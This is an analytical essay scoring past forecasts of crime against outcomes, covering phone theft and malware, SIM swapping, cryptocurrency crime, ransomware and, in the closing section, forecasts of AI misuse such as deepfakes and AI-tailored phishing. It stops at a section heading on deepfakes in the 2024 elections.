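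The national survey shows a similar fall. The figures below come from the UK's statistics office (ONS) and from later reports of the same survey by What Mobile (*More than 820,000 people had their phone stolen last year*), the Home Office (*Mobile Phones*, 2025) and the price comparison site Uswitch (press release, 2026).

| Survey year (to March) | Victims of phone theft in England and Wales |
|---|---|
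| 2008/09 | 908,000 |
| 2009/10 | 759,000 |
| 2011/12 | 826,000 |
| 2013/14 | 784,000 |
| 2014/15 | 538,000 |
| 2023/24 | 235,000 |
| 2024/25 | 272,000 |

ONS credited the new iPhone software with only part of the fall in 2014/15.

### How thieves got round the lock

Farrell warned, while thefts were falling, that the fall might not last. If an owner could reverse the lock, thieves might learn to reverse it too, and then reprogramming and export would weaken it as they had weakened the blacklist. For some years this looked too gloomy, but by 2026 London's police were describing much the same trade. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*, gangs can export, reactivate and resell a stolen phone within days, sometimes for more than it cost new in London. Farrell identified the right weakness but gave no date or probability, so the warning can't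 have a Brier score.

A 2015 forecast that phone theft would return would have been right about snatching but wrong about the total. The Home Office's *Crackdown to halt rise in phone thefts* put snatch thefts at more than 200 a day in England and Wales, the highest rate in over a decade. But the survey's total for phone theft in 2024/25 was only half that of 2014/15, assuming the question has stayed comparable. Snatching probably rose while quieter thefts, such as those from bags and pub tables, became rarer.

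In Uswitch's own poll of 2,000 adults, 15% said someone had stolen their phone in the past two years. Uswitch scaled this up to 8.3 million thefts. That is about 4.1 million a year, 15 times the official figure. Unlike the official figure, the poll covered Scotland and Northern Ireland, but their populations are far too small to explain the gap. False or misdated answers, a known problem in surveys of rare crimes, could explain much of it.

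Phone thefts have since fallen again, at least in London. Police there recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* (2026). The count for January to August 2026 was 39,793, down 19% on the same months of 2025. According to the ONS, police-recorded theft from the person (which includes pickpocketing and snatching) fell 20% across England and Wales in the year to June 2026, to 115,891, which is close to the level of early 2020.

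In *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), the Metropolitan Police credit their own work for the decline and report more than 700 arrests in a single month. They had also given manufacturers until 1 June 2026 to add stronger protection, and threatened to ask for a law if the manufacturers refused. This is the stage of the crime harvest at which outsiders put pressure on the maker. London's thefts were already falling in 2025, so the deadline can't have started the decline.

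A more specific forecast did worse. *Anticipating Mobile Phone 'Smart Wallet' Crime* (Farrell and Whitehead, 2008) suggested that the next wave of theft might come when phones doubled as wallets. The survey total fell the following year and was well below its 2008/09 level in every later year in the table. The forecast may have helped prevent the thefts it described, because the British phone industry later announced precautions such as a PIN for larger payments and automatic checks for several payments in quick succession. Thieves do sometimes use a stolen phone to take its owner's money, and Uswitch describes a Londoner whose cards were emptied within an hour. But the organised trade the police describe is mainly in the handsets.

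### Phone malware

Cabir, the first worm to spread from phone to phone, appeared in June 2004. It travelled by Bluetooth, so it could reach only phones within about ten metres, and the owner had to accept the file. It did little except drain the battery. Security firms nevertheless predicted a wave of phone malware almost every year for more than a decade afterwards.

The forecasters had some technical grounds for concern. Phones were turning into small computers with weak defences and a permanent connection. *On cellular botnets* (2009) used measurements and simulation to show that 11,750 hijacked phones could degrade service by 93% across a region the size of a telephone area code. But nobody knew how many phones were actually infected.

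In *The Core of the Matter*, Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) made the first serious attempt to measure how many phones were infected with malware. A phone looks up a website's address in the domain name system before contacting it. The researchers took three months of these lookups from a major US phone network and searched them for addresses that known phone malware used. They found 3,492 infected devices among more than 380 million, or about 0.0009%. The whole United States had fewer mobile subscriptions than that, so the team probably counted many phones more than once. But even if the network had only 50 million phones, the rate would be 0.007%. The method misses unidentified malware and anything a phone does over Wi-Fi.

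Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah (2015) inspected the traffic itself on a large US network, along with its security logs, and found that threats affected 0.17% of devices. That is nearly 200 times the earlier rate of 0.0009%, though "threats" is probably a broader category than infections by known malware. Lever (2017), in *Characterizing Malicious Traffic on Cellular Networks*, acknowledged that the true extent of infection was "still not well understood". Even the higher rate makes the botnet scenario unlikely. To contain 11,750 affected phones, a region would need nearly seven million phones at the higher rate or 1.3 billion at the lower one, and a single gang would have to control all the affected phones.

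For 2018, the British security firm Sophos forecast "An explosion of Android malware on Google Play and elsewhere", but did not say how much growth would count as an explosion. Google reported that 0.45% of the Android devices its scanner covered had a harmful app that year, down from 0.56% in 2017. Google has an interest in reporting a low figure, and its scanner misses harmful apps it does not recognise. But The Parallax also judged that Google had done "remarkably well" at keeping malware out of its app store, apart from apps that committed advertising fraud. If "explosion" means a sharp rise in a user's risk, the forecast was wrong.

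One reason was that most people get their phone software from a single app store, whose owner can check each app before offering it and remove it later. In Google's figures for 2018, devices that also installed apps from elsewhere were about eight times as likely to have a harmful app as those that used only Google's store. Part of that difference may be because people who install apps from unknown websites are less careful in general.

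Phones also run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading another app's data or changing the system without permission. A malicious game on an older PC could often read whatever its user could read, including saved passwords, but on a phone the game's author has to find a rare flaw or persuade the owner to grant access.

Criminals also needed a way to make money from an infected phone. Early phone malware often sent texts to premium-rate numbers that the criminals controlled. In late 2012, Android began asking owners to confirm such texts. Criminals who wanted card numbers or passwords could already get them by phishing, which worked on every make of phone and needed no approval from an app store.

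Malware did take hold where it gave criminals direct access to bank accounts. A banking trojan is a malicious app that poses as a useful one. When the victim opens their bank's app, the trojan covers it with a fake login page, and it can also read the security codes that the bank sends by text. FluBot, one of the most successful, spread through Europe and beyond from late 2020 until a police operation involving 11 countries shut it down in 2022. An attack typically began with a text about a missed parcel that contained a link. The gang's main skill was getting victims to take the necessary steps, which were to follow the link, install an app from outside Google's store despite the phone's warnings, and give that app wide control over the phone.

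### The frauds that forecasters underrated

SIM swapping lets a criminal take over a victim's phone number without exploiting any flaw in the phone, so a forecaster who examined only the handset would have missed the risk. The criminal poses as the victim and tells the phone company that the SIM card is lost, or bribes an employee, and the company moves the number to a card that the criminal holds. Banks had adopted login codes sent by text to make accounts safer, but after the swap these codes go to the criminal, who can use them to reset the passwords on the victim's email, bank and cryptocurrency accounts.

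SIM swapping grew quickly in the United States and then shrank. The FBI received 320 complaints over the three years from 2018 to 2020, 2,026 in 2022, and 982 in 2024, when reported losses were $26 million. Press accounts of the 2025 figures conflict. CyberScoop reports that SIM swapping made up 10% of complaints about the five leading cyber threats, but the share is 7% in the FBI chart reproduced by Security Point Break. Since the FBI logged about 3,600 ransomware complaints, these shares imply about 1,000 or about 650 SIM-swapping complaints, at most one in a thousand of all complaints that year. American regulators adopted rules in 2023 that make phone companies check a customer's identity before moving a number, so the rise and fall may be another crime harvest.

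Complaints probably understate the damage, because a victim may report the stolen money under another crime category. The losses are also heavy-tailed. One American investor lost about $24 million in cryptocurrency through a SIM swap in 2018, nearly as much as the combined losses of all the victims who reported SIM swaps to the FBI for 2024.

Text-message phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank, a courier or a public body, reaches far more people. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times the figure for 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The losses are hard to trace to the texts. In 2024 the FBI received about 59,000 complaints about fake demands for road tolls, many of them sent by text, but reported losses were only about $130,000, or roughly $2 per complaint. Many of the people who complained had spotted the fraud.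 Others may have entered card details that thieves used later, and those losses would appear as card fraud.

Victims lose much larger sums in payments they approve themselves. The Parallax found an early example on phones. Some of the worst app trouble of 2018, the year of Sophos's forecast, came from iPhone health apps that tricked people into approving an expensive purchase with the fingerprint reader, which worked as Apple had designed it.

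The FBI lists the ten costliest types of crime reported to it for 2025. In seven of them the victim, or an employee of the victim, usually sends the money:

- investment fraud, $8.6 billion;
- business email compromise, $3 billion;
- fake technical or customer support, $2.1 billion;
- romance and similar confidence frauds, $929 million;
- impersonation of government officials, $798 million;
- goods or payments that never arrive, $503 million;
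- fake jobs, $363 million.

Together they come to about $16.3 billion, or 78% of all reported losses. The FBI's figures cover computers as well as phones, so they don't show how much of this money criminals took through phones. In Britain in 2025, losses from payments that victims approved were more than five times those from remote banking fraud.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales shows that deception grew while attacks on devices declined. For the year to June 2026, ONS estimates 4.5 million frauds, 34% more than for the year to March 2017. Computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, fell by 54% over the same period to 817,000 incidents, despite a 23% rise in the last year. Of those, 689,000 involved unauthorised access to personal information, leaving about 128,000 of all other kinds, including viruses. When ONS first tested the questions in 2015, it estimated 2.5 million incidents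 of computer misuse, most commonly virus infections.

### What the offender would earn

The forecasts that failed started from the technology, the same mistake Project 2020 made. Forecasters expected criminals to infect phones because the software was weak, and thieves to steal phones for the money they would hold. The better forecasts started from how much a criminal could make. Farrell's warning about the remote lock was based on who would buy a stolen phone and whether it would work for them. The same paper reports an experienced police officer's guess that stealing two handsets a day was easier and more profitable than dealing drugs. A forecaster could have checked that guess against street prices.

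A new weakness matters to a thief only if exploiting it pays better than the thief's existing methods. Suppose a gang sends a million texts (the numbers are invented). If one recipient in 20,000 installs a banking trojan and loses £1,000, the gang takes £50,000. If one in 10,000 can be talked into sending £2,000, it takes £200,000 and needs no programmer. The gang will choose the scam, even though the trojan works and a study of phone security would rightly call it a threat. It will switch to the trojan only if banks block more than three-quarters of the scam payments or the trojan becomes at least four times as profitable. A forecaster who expects a wave of trojans should therefore be able to say which of these will happen, and by when.

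The most profitable crimes are easier to identify in hindsight than in advance, but the growth of text-message phishing could reasonably have been predicted in 2004. Criminals were already sending fake bank emails and could use the same deception in text messages. SIM swapping was harder to foresee. Few criminals had a reason to steal a phone number until banks relied on text messages for security. The largest thefts also required cryptocurrency, which did not exist until 2009 and which thieves could move in minutes without a bank being able to reverse the transfer.

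## Scoring the forecasts of cryptocurrency crime

Forecasts of crime paid for with digital money began about twenty years before Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, started in January 2009. Bitcoin lets people pay each other online without a bank, and it records every payment in a public ledger called the blockchain. The ledger shows the addresses that sent and received each payment, but not who controls those addresses. Forecasters came to disagree mainly about whether police could identify the owners.

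### Forecasts made before Bitcoin

*The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) dates from mid-1988, when Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, handed it out at a cryptography conference. May expected people to do business online without learning each other's legal names, and wrote that "Interactions over networks will be untraceable". He also predicted that reputations would matter far more than credit ratings, and that there would be markets in stolen goods and even in assassination and extortion. He thought ten more years of faster computers would make all this affordable, so his forecast was due by about 1998.

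Six years later, in *Cyphernomicon*, May claimed credit for having foreseen anonymous communication, reputation systems and remailers, which strip the sender's name from an email. The claim is fair, but May's own circle, the Cypherpunks, had helped to build these things, which made them easier to predict. The large anonymous markets had not appeared by 1998. They came in 2011 with Silk Road, a site where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin and hid their location with the Tor network. *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) describes how buyers on such markets rate sellers much as they do on eBay, and how sellers depend on their ratings. May had described this trade accurately but expected it 13 years too early. Reputation alone wasn't enough to run it, so the sites also held buyers' money until the seller shipped the goods, and several operators disappeared with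 that money.

Jim Bell's forecast was more extreme. *Assassination Politics* (Bell, 1997) proposed a fund that would pay anonymous digital cash to whoever correctly predicted the date of a named official's death. The killer would know the date and could collect the prize without being identified. In *re: Assassination Politics*, a message from January 1996, Bell called these developments all but technologically inevitable. A site called Assassination Market opened in 2013 and accepted bitcoin, and a later edition of Bell's essay reprints an article about its creator. No deaths are known to have resulted from the site.

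Bell's forecast can't strictly fail, because "inevitable" has no deadline. But the technology it called for has existed for well over a decade, which counts heavily against the forecast. Bell treated technology as the only obstacle, but a donor must also trust an anonymous stranger to hold the prize and pay it out, and the stranger earns more by keeping it. Other sites that offered killings for bitcoin have turned out to be frauds that kept the money.

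### The extortion virus of 1996

Young and Yung's *Cryptovirology* (1996) did much better because they worked out a crime step by step and then built the program for it. They started with a failed attempt, the AIDS Information Trojan of 1989, which scrambled a victim's hard drive after 90 restarts and demanded a fee. The program contained the key to undo the damage, so an expert could extract it and no victim had to pay.

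Adam Young and Moti Yung, of Columbia University and IBM, removed that weakness with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock data with the public key but only the holder of the private key can unlock it.

1. The attacker puts the public key in the virus and keeps the private key.
2. On each computer, the virus makes a new random key and locks the victim's files with it.
3. The virus locks the random key with the public key and erases the original.
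4. The victim sends the attacker the locked key and a ransom. The attacker unlocks the key and sends it back.

Taking the virus apart doesn't help the victim, because the private key was never in it. Victims can't help each other either, because each computer has a different random key. The pair's Macintosh test virus was under seven kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. Their forecast of what such a virus could do was nearly perfect, and ransomware still works in much the same way. They also recommended the right defence, frequent backups.

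They described the money in much less detail. The virus would show the victim a phone number to call. They added that attacks could cost victims dollars "if electronic money is implemented", and imagined a virus that locked the electronic cash on someone's computer until the owner handed over half.

Ransomware became a large criminal business only after CryptoLocker appeared in 2013, 17 years later. In *Cryptovirology*, a retrospective in Communications of the ACM, the pair recalled critics who insisted that no victim would ever pay, and they blamed the neglect on people's resistance to new ideas. That resistance may explain why defenders were slow to act, but it doesn't explain why criminals were also slow, since they didn't need to convince reviewers.

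Criminals lacked a way to collect money from thousands of strangers without getting caught. Victims of the AIDS Trojan were told to post their payment to a PO box in Panama. Later gangs used prepaid vouchers, which worked for small sums but depended on companies that could block them. Few homes had a permanent internet connection in 1996, which may also have held ransomware back. But millions had one by the mid-2000s, and ransomware stayed small for years afterwards, so the payment problem better explains most of the delay. Later data fit this explanation, since nearly all the ransomware payments that American financial firms reported for 2022 to 2024 were in bitcoin, according to Payment Expert (2025).

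Bitcoin also had to grow before it could support such a business. In spring 2012 the FBI estimated the bitcoin economy at $35 million to $44 million. Reported ransomware payments in 2023 were about $1.1 billion, at least 25 times as much. A forecaster in 1996 could have allowed for this with a condition: "Within ten years of the launch of a digital currency that works without a bank, extortion by encryption will earn criminals over $100 million a year." By 2017, eight years after Bitcoin's launch, Young and Yung were citing an estimate of $1 billion a year.

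### The FBI's assessment of April 2012

The FBI's first known assessment of Bitcoin is the best official forecast to score, because some of its judgements came with confidence levels. It leaked in May 2012, and Softpedia's *FBI Confirms Bitcoin Report but Denies Making It Public* reported that the bureau had confirmed it was genuine. The table lists the main judgements that appeared in press and legal coverage, drawn from Hoffberger's *Leaked FBI report points to fears of Bitcoin's expansion*, Mello's *Information Highwaymen Will Follow the Cybermoney* (2012), and the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2013).

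| Judgement in 2012 | Confidence or wording | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber criminals would treat Bitcoin as one more way to pay, beside older virtual currencies such as WebMoney | Medium confidence, "in the near term" | Bitcoin became the main currency for ransoms within about four years | Right at first, then wrong |
| Police would, over time, be able to identify criminal users, especially when they exchanged bitcoin for ordinary money | Medium confidence | Police traced many users this way | Right |
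| Bitcoin would keep attracting criminals who wanted to move or steal money | "Likely" | It did | Right |
| If Bitcoin stabilised and grew, it would become more useful for crime offline | Conditional | Bitcoin grew and drug sales with it, but its price never stabilised | Right in substance, void as worded |
| Bitcoin might attract launderers, human traffickers and terrorists | "Might" | Launderers used it heavily | Can't fail |

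In American intelligence writing, a confidence level describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the event is, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely. To calculate a Brier score, a reader has to supply a probability. If "medium confidence" meant a 70% chance and both judgements with that label were right, the average score is 0.09. If the one about WebMoney was wrong, the average is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Which score applies depends on whether "near term" meant one year or four.

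The WebMoney judgement proved wrong partly because of later law enforcement action. The FBI had reasoned that criminals had "little reason to abandon" the established currencies, but in May 2013 American prosecutors gave them a reason by shutting down Liberty Reserve, a centralised digital currency popular with criminals, and charging its founders. Bitcoin had no central operator to shut down. By February 2022 an FBI official was calling cryptocurrency "the only game in town" for extortion payments, as Bloomberg News (2022) reported.

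The FBI drew its evidence from earlier digital currencies as well as from Bitcoin. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal lists several Bitcoin cases in the assessment, including nearly $20,000 in donations to the hacking group LulzSec and an attempt to sell $7 million of stolen coins. Digital Transactions' *In Wake of FBI Report, Bitcoin Backer Says Benefits Outweigh Risk* therefore overstated the role of the older currencies when it reported that the conclusions came from cases involving e-Gold and WebMoney, not from Bitcoin. The older currencies were a sensible reference class because Bitcoin was only three years old. Their history suggested that criminals would adopt Bitcoin and that its weak spot would be where it connected to the banking system.

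Another early forecast erred in the opposite direction. When a bitcoin cost about $15, ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in money laundering, argued that Bitcoin's scarcity would keep criminals from laundering much money through it. Only about half of the eventual 21 million coins existed, and owners were holding most of those as investments. All the existing coins were worth roughly $160 million, so the argument was correct at that price. But each coin can move more money as its price rises, and launderers can reuse coins. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) estimates that more than $82 billion was laundered through all cryptocurrencies in 2025.

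### The prediction about terrorists

Officials and researchers have predicted since at least 2012 that terrorists would move to cryptocurrency. Brown's *Bitcoin is a potential tool for terrorists, FBI warns in 2012 report* describes an FBI document from about that time that warned of "extremists" using Bitcoin. The released copy blacks out any analysis behind the warning, and one of its two examples is Silk Road, a drug market.

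*Terrorist Use of Virtual Currencies* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found scattered cases. Groups in Gaza had asked supporters for bitcoin, and there were isolated reports of its use by Islamic State. The researchers said they could not yet know whether these cases were the start of a trend. They also distinguished the danger of a single attack, which may cost too little for any financial control to catch, from the strategic threat of a group funding itself with virtual currency on a large scale.

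In August 2020 the United States moved to seize cryptocurrency belonging to Hamas, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. That December, The Soufan Center (2020), a security research group, judged that terrorists were nevertheless "increasingly likely to use cryptocurrency to accumulate and store wealth". The phrase would be true whether the chance had risen from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 90%.

Forecasts that some terrorists would use cryptocurrency had come true by 2017, but there is no good evidence that it has replaced cash, informal money transfer and state sponsors as their main source of funds, as a stronger forecast would require. The best sign of its limits came in April 2023, when Hamas's armed wing announced that, to protect its donors, it would stop taking bitcoin donations. Each donor leaves a permanent record on bitcoin's public ledger, which makes it a poor way to collect money for a banned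 group.

Current claims are hard to use because they group terrorists with other offenders. An advisory from the Senate Banking Committee, written to oppose a cryptocurrency bill, says services that disguise the origin of coins launder "billions for terrorists, rogue states, cartels, or criminals". That could be true even if almost none of the money were for terrorists. Totals also depend on who counts as a terrorist. The United States lists Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, so a total that includes them will rise when Iran evades sanctions, whatever smaller groups do.

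Officials have more recently worried about stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied in value to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. According to Transparency International U.S. (2026), the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, described in 2026 how people misuse stablecoins through wallets that no company manages. A forecaster who wanted to turn this into a forecast about terrorism would have to name the groups, give the share of their income that comes from stablecoins and choose a source. The share is the hardest to give because nobody outside the groups knows their total income.

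### Why the illegal share is 46% or under 1%

Foley and colleagues estimated that 46% of bitcoin transactions were illegal. Chainalysis sells blockchain tracing to police, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put the illicit share of cryptocurrency volume in 2024 at 0.14%. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, but they measure different things.

| Source | Period | Share that is illegal | Share of what |
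|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | January 2009 to April 2017 | 46% | Bitcoin transactions, after exclusions |
| Foley and colleagues | January 2009 to April 2017 | 23% | Dollar value of the same transactions |
| Makarov and Schoar | 2020 | Under 3% | Bitcoin volume |
| Chainalysis | 2023, revised | 0.61% | Volume of all cryptocurrencies it can attribute |
| Chainalysis | 2024, first estimate | 0.14% | The same |
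| TRM Labs | 2025 | 1.2% | Overall cryptocurrency volume |

The denominator explains part of the gap. Foley and colleagues measured the illegal share of trade in goods and services, so they excluded transfers that weren't trade. They began with 815.4 million transfers and removed 208.3 million fees and rewards to the computers that run the network, 88.4 million transfers involving exchanges, 71.1 million payments of "change" back to the sender, and 144.7 million transfers worth less than a dollar. Their 46% is a share of the remaining 303 million or so, which makes about 139 million illegal transfers. That is only 17% of the original total. By dollar value, the illegal share of trade was 23% instead of 46%, because illegal users made smaller payments.

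The illegal share of bitcoin activity also depends on the period measured. Foley and colleagues found that this share had been falling since 2016, even though the amount of illegal activity kept rising, because speculators were arriving faster than criminals. Their data stop in April 2017, before the largest waves of speculation.

But neither the denominator nor the period can explain the difference in dollar totals. Foley and colleagues estimated illegal bitcoin activity at about $76 billion a year in 2017. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2022) estimated it at $2.4 billion in 2020. Illegal trade almost certainly didn't fall by 97% in three years, so most of the gap must come from differences in method.

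Foley and colleagues tried to estimate hidden crime as well as known crime. They started with known cases, such as users whose bitcoin the police had seized. One method sorted everyone into two communities according to who traded with whom. The other looked for behaviour that predicted crime, such as using services that mix people's coins together. The first method spreads mistakes, because wrongly marking one busy address as illegal makes its trading partners look more suspicious, and then their partners too. Chainalysis instead counts money that reaches addresses it has already linked to crime, so it misses criminals it has not yet found.

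Chainalysis's figure is too low, and Foley's is probably too high. For recent years, the true share is likely to be closer to Chainalysis's figure, since even ten times its revised share for 2023 would be about 6%. Foley's 46% is an estimate for one currency before May 2017 and leaves out trading on exchanges, so it doesn't measure the illegal share of cryptocurrency today.

### Totals that rise after the year is over

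In its newest report, Chainalysis estimates that illicit cryptocurrency flows reached at least $154 billion in 2025, up 162% from 2024, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. The company also raised its total for 2024 from a first estimate of $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion, though a 162% rise implies a 2024 figure nearer $59 billion. A year earlier, it had raised its total for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion.

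The totals go up because investigators keep linking old addresses to criminals. When a court unseals a case or a government sanctions a company, the firm can add each payment those addresses received to the total for the year it was made. The 2023 total from TRM Labs, a rival firm, also grew, from $34.8 billion to more than $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*.

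These revisions can reverse the verdict on a forecast. Suppose somebody predicted in December 2023 that illicit flows would rise in 2024.

- Chainalysis's first figure for 2024 ($40.9 billion) is 11% below its revised figure for 2023 ($46.1 billion), so the forecast was wrong.
- Its revised figure for 2024 ($57.2 billion) is 24% above the same figure for 2023, so the forecast was right.
- Its first figure for 2024 is 69% above its first figure for 2023 ($24.2 billion), so the forecast was right by a wide margin.

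The third comparison is the fairest because both figures had the same time to mature. A usable question for next year is whether Chainalysis's first published total for 2026 will exceed its first total for 2025, which was $154 billion.

Even then, a forecaster has to know what the total includes. Most of the jump in 2025 came from countries under sanctions. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that money reaching sanctioned entities rose 694%. A7A5, a Russian token tied to the rouble, handled more than $93.3 billion, according to crypto.news. A Russian company that uses it to pay a supplier may be breaking American law, but it isn't stealing from anyone. Crime against victims rose too, and The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* says that 2025 would have been a record even without the sanctioned entities.

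TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) separately arrives at a similar total, $158 billion in illicit flows in 2025. That was up nearly 145%, yet the illicit share of all volume fell from 1.3% to 1.2%. TRM puts the share at 2.7% when it uses a narrower denominator.

### The crimes that grew

Early forecasters named some of the crimes that later became large, but did not predict how big they would get. Ransomware is the clearest example. Payments reported to the US Treasury rose 77% in 2023, to about $1.1 billion across 1,512 attacks. In 2024 they fell to $734 million, though the number of attacks barely changed, at 1,476. The average payment dropped by about a third after police disrupted two of the largest gangs, LockBit and ALPHV/BlackCat. A forecast that extended the 2023 trend would have been badly wrong. The Treasury's figures, which come from reports by financial firms, are many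 times larger than the ransomware losses that victims report to the FBI.

Investment scams, which caused the largest losses of any crime in the FBI's figures for 2025, take far more. Criminals befriend a victim online, show them invented profits and persuade them to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a fake trading site. The 2012 judgements in the table are about criminals who already had dirty money to move or who stole coins by hacking, not ordinary people buying coins and handing them over. That would have been hard to foresee in 2012, when buying bitcoin took some technical skill, but it is an old confidence trick that also grew on mobile phones.

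The FBI foresaw theft, but not its scale or that North Korea would be the main thief. Its largest example in 2012 was the $7 million in stolen coins. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, more than 200 times as much. North Korea stole over $2 billion in total that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A government under sanctions has a stronger motive to steal than an ordinary thief, and its hackers don't fear arrest at home.

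### How police traced the untraceable

May's forecast that online dealings would be untraceable was wrong for Bitcoin, the currency most criminals chose. An account in Schneier's *De-anonymizing Bitcoin* calls Bitcoin "practically the opposite of untraceable" because its ledger keeps a permanent record of criminals' payments.

Investigators begin tracing by grouping addresses. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, the same person almost certainly controls both, since spending from an address requires its private key. If another payment draws on B and C, all three addresses go in the same group. Investigators also follow "peel chains", in which somebody repeatedly spends a little from a large sum and sends the rest to a new address. To identify the owner, they look for a payment to an exchange and demand the customer's details from it.

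The last step worked because exchanges had to know who their customers were. The FBI had hoped for such rules in 2012, and in March 2013 the US Treasury told exchanges that they had to keep records and report suspicious payments, as banks do. The forecast that police would catch users when they converted currency came true partly because the government required this of exchanges.

May could answer that Bitcoin was never the system the manifesto described, and that newer currencies such as Monero and Zcash, which hide payments much better, come closer. Some criminals use them. City A.M.'s *Bitcoin still "currency of choice" for cybercriminals… for now* reported that, after the 2016 theft from the exchange Bitfinex, Europol said criminals might soon switch to newer currencies. But ransomware gangs still took nearly all their payments in bitcoin in 2024, probably because victims in a hurry can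 buy it easily. In other crimes, criminals switched to stablecoins, which made up 84% of illicit volume in 2025. Stablecoins are no harder to trace than bitcoin, and the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze them.

Criminals have therefore often preferred money that is easy to buy and spend over money that is hard to trace. They can lose the money as a result. In 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in bitcoin, and within weeks the FBI recovered most of the coins, by then worth $2.3 million, as CryptoSlate reported. Agents used the ledger to find the right address, but they also needed its private key, and they did not explain how they got it.

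Police can often trace stolen or laundered money without being able to recover it. Burns Koven (2026), of Chainalysis, told the US Senate that tracing helps to find further victims and seize stolen funds. Yet Chinese-language laundering networks, which Chainalysis can observe and measure, grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years and handled $16.1 billion in 2025. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within a week, and anyone could watch the coins move between addresses, but Bybit never recovered most of them.

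## Scoring the AI misuse forecasts that have come due

A forecast of AI misuse can be right about the technology but wrong about the crime. In 2018, it was likely that computers would soon make convincing fake videos of politicians, but much less likely that those videos would throw elections into chaos. Each forecast therefore needs two scores, one for what AI became able to do and one for the damage people did with it. A large experiment in biology has tested a further question, whether ordinary people can use AI's abilities for a real task.

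### The early lists

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their horizon ended in February 2023. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, more finely targeted and harder to trace. In particular, they expected it to weaken the trade-off in fraud between sending a crude message to millions of people and sending a convincing one to a few. They listed 19 possible misuses without probabilities and said these were not "definitive forecasts". The list can still be checked against later events, and six entries show how it fared.

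| Possible misuse | Could AI do it by February 2023? | Had it done much known harm by then? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages tailored to each victim | Yes | No | Became common |
| Automated hacking | In part | No | AI did most of the work in several break-ins from 2025 |
| Chatbots that bargain with ransomware victims | Yes, crudely | No | One gang advertised the service in 2025 |
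| Swarms of drones in terrorists' hands | Only armies had them | No | No known case |
| Fake videos of national leaders | Yes | No; a fake surrender by Ukraine's president in 2022 fooled few people | Common in elections |
| State surveillance of dissidents | Yes | Yes, notably in China | Continued |

By the deadline, AI could do most of these things, but only surveillance had caused much harm, and that harm had begun before 2018. Several of the other harms arrived two or three years late. A reader who took the five-year horizon as a forecast of crime would have prepared for the right threats, but too early.

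One of the stories that accompanied the list shows how the forecast of harm went wrong. Criminals use AI to build ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each, for a total of at least €6 billion. The ransom payments that American financial firms reported to the US Treasury for 2023 came to about $1.1 billion, an average of more than $700,000 per reported attack. Ransomware gangs had found that they could make more money from a few large organisations than from many phone owners.

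Brundage and colleagues also cited a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. As with the Pew surveys, that figure is a share of people, not a probability. In February 2018 the team knew of no documented case of attackers using AI. An early fraud with a cloned voice, which cost a British energy company €220,000, came in March 2019, too late to count. But one malicious use did spread within the 12 months. In late 2017 people began posting sexual videos with other people's faces swapped in. Brundage and colleagues mentioned these videos only in a passage on online platforms, as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see, and none of the 19 entries covers them.

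In February 2019 University College London invited 31 people from universities, government and business to rank AI-enabled crimes that might appear within 15 years. They rated each crime on four scales: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how easy it would be to commit, and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers added harm to profit, added ease to difficulty of stopping, and took the lower of the two sums as the crime's score, so a crime had to be both damaging and feasible to rank high.

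The six crimes in the top group were faked audio or video of a person, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, sabotage of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. About halfway through the forecast period, criminals commonly use AI for impersonation and phishing, and propagandists use it for fake news. Extortionists have used faked sexual images, though not on the automated scale the forecast described. There is no known terrorist attack with a driverless car and no known large-scale sabotage of an AI-controlled system.

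The forecasts at the bottom of the ranking held up worse. The group was least concerned about forgery, meaning fake art or music sold under a false name, because a computer that could imitate a painter's style still couldn't make a physical painting that would fool an auction house. That obstacle doesn't apply to music, and in September 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play AI-generated songs. The group also ranked AI-assisted stalking low because it thought each offence harms one person and can't be done at scale. That reasoning failed for sexual deepfakes, which didn't have a category of their own among the 18.

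### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

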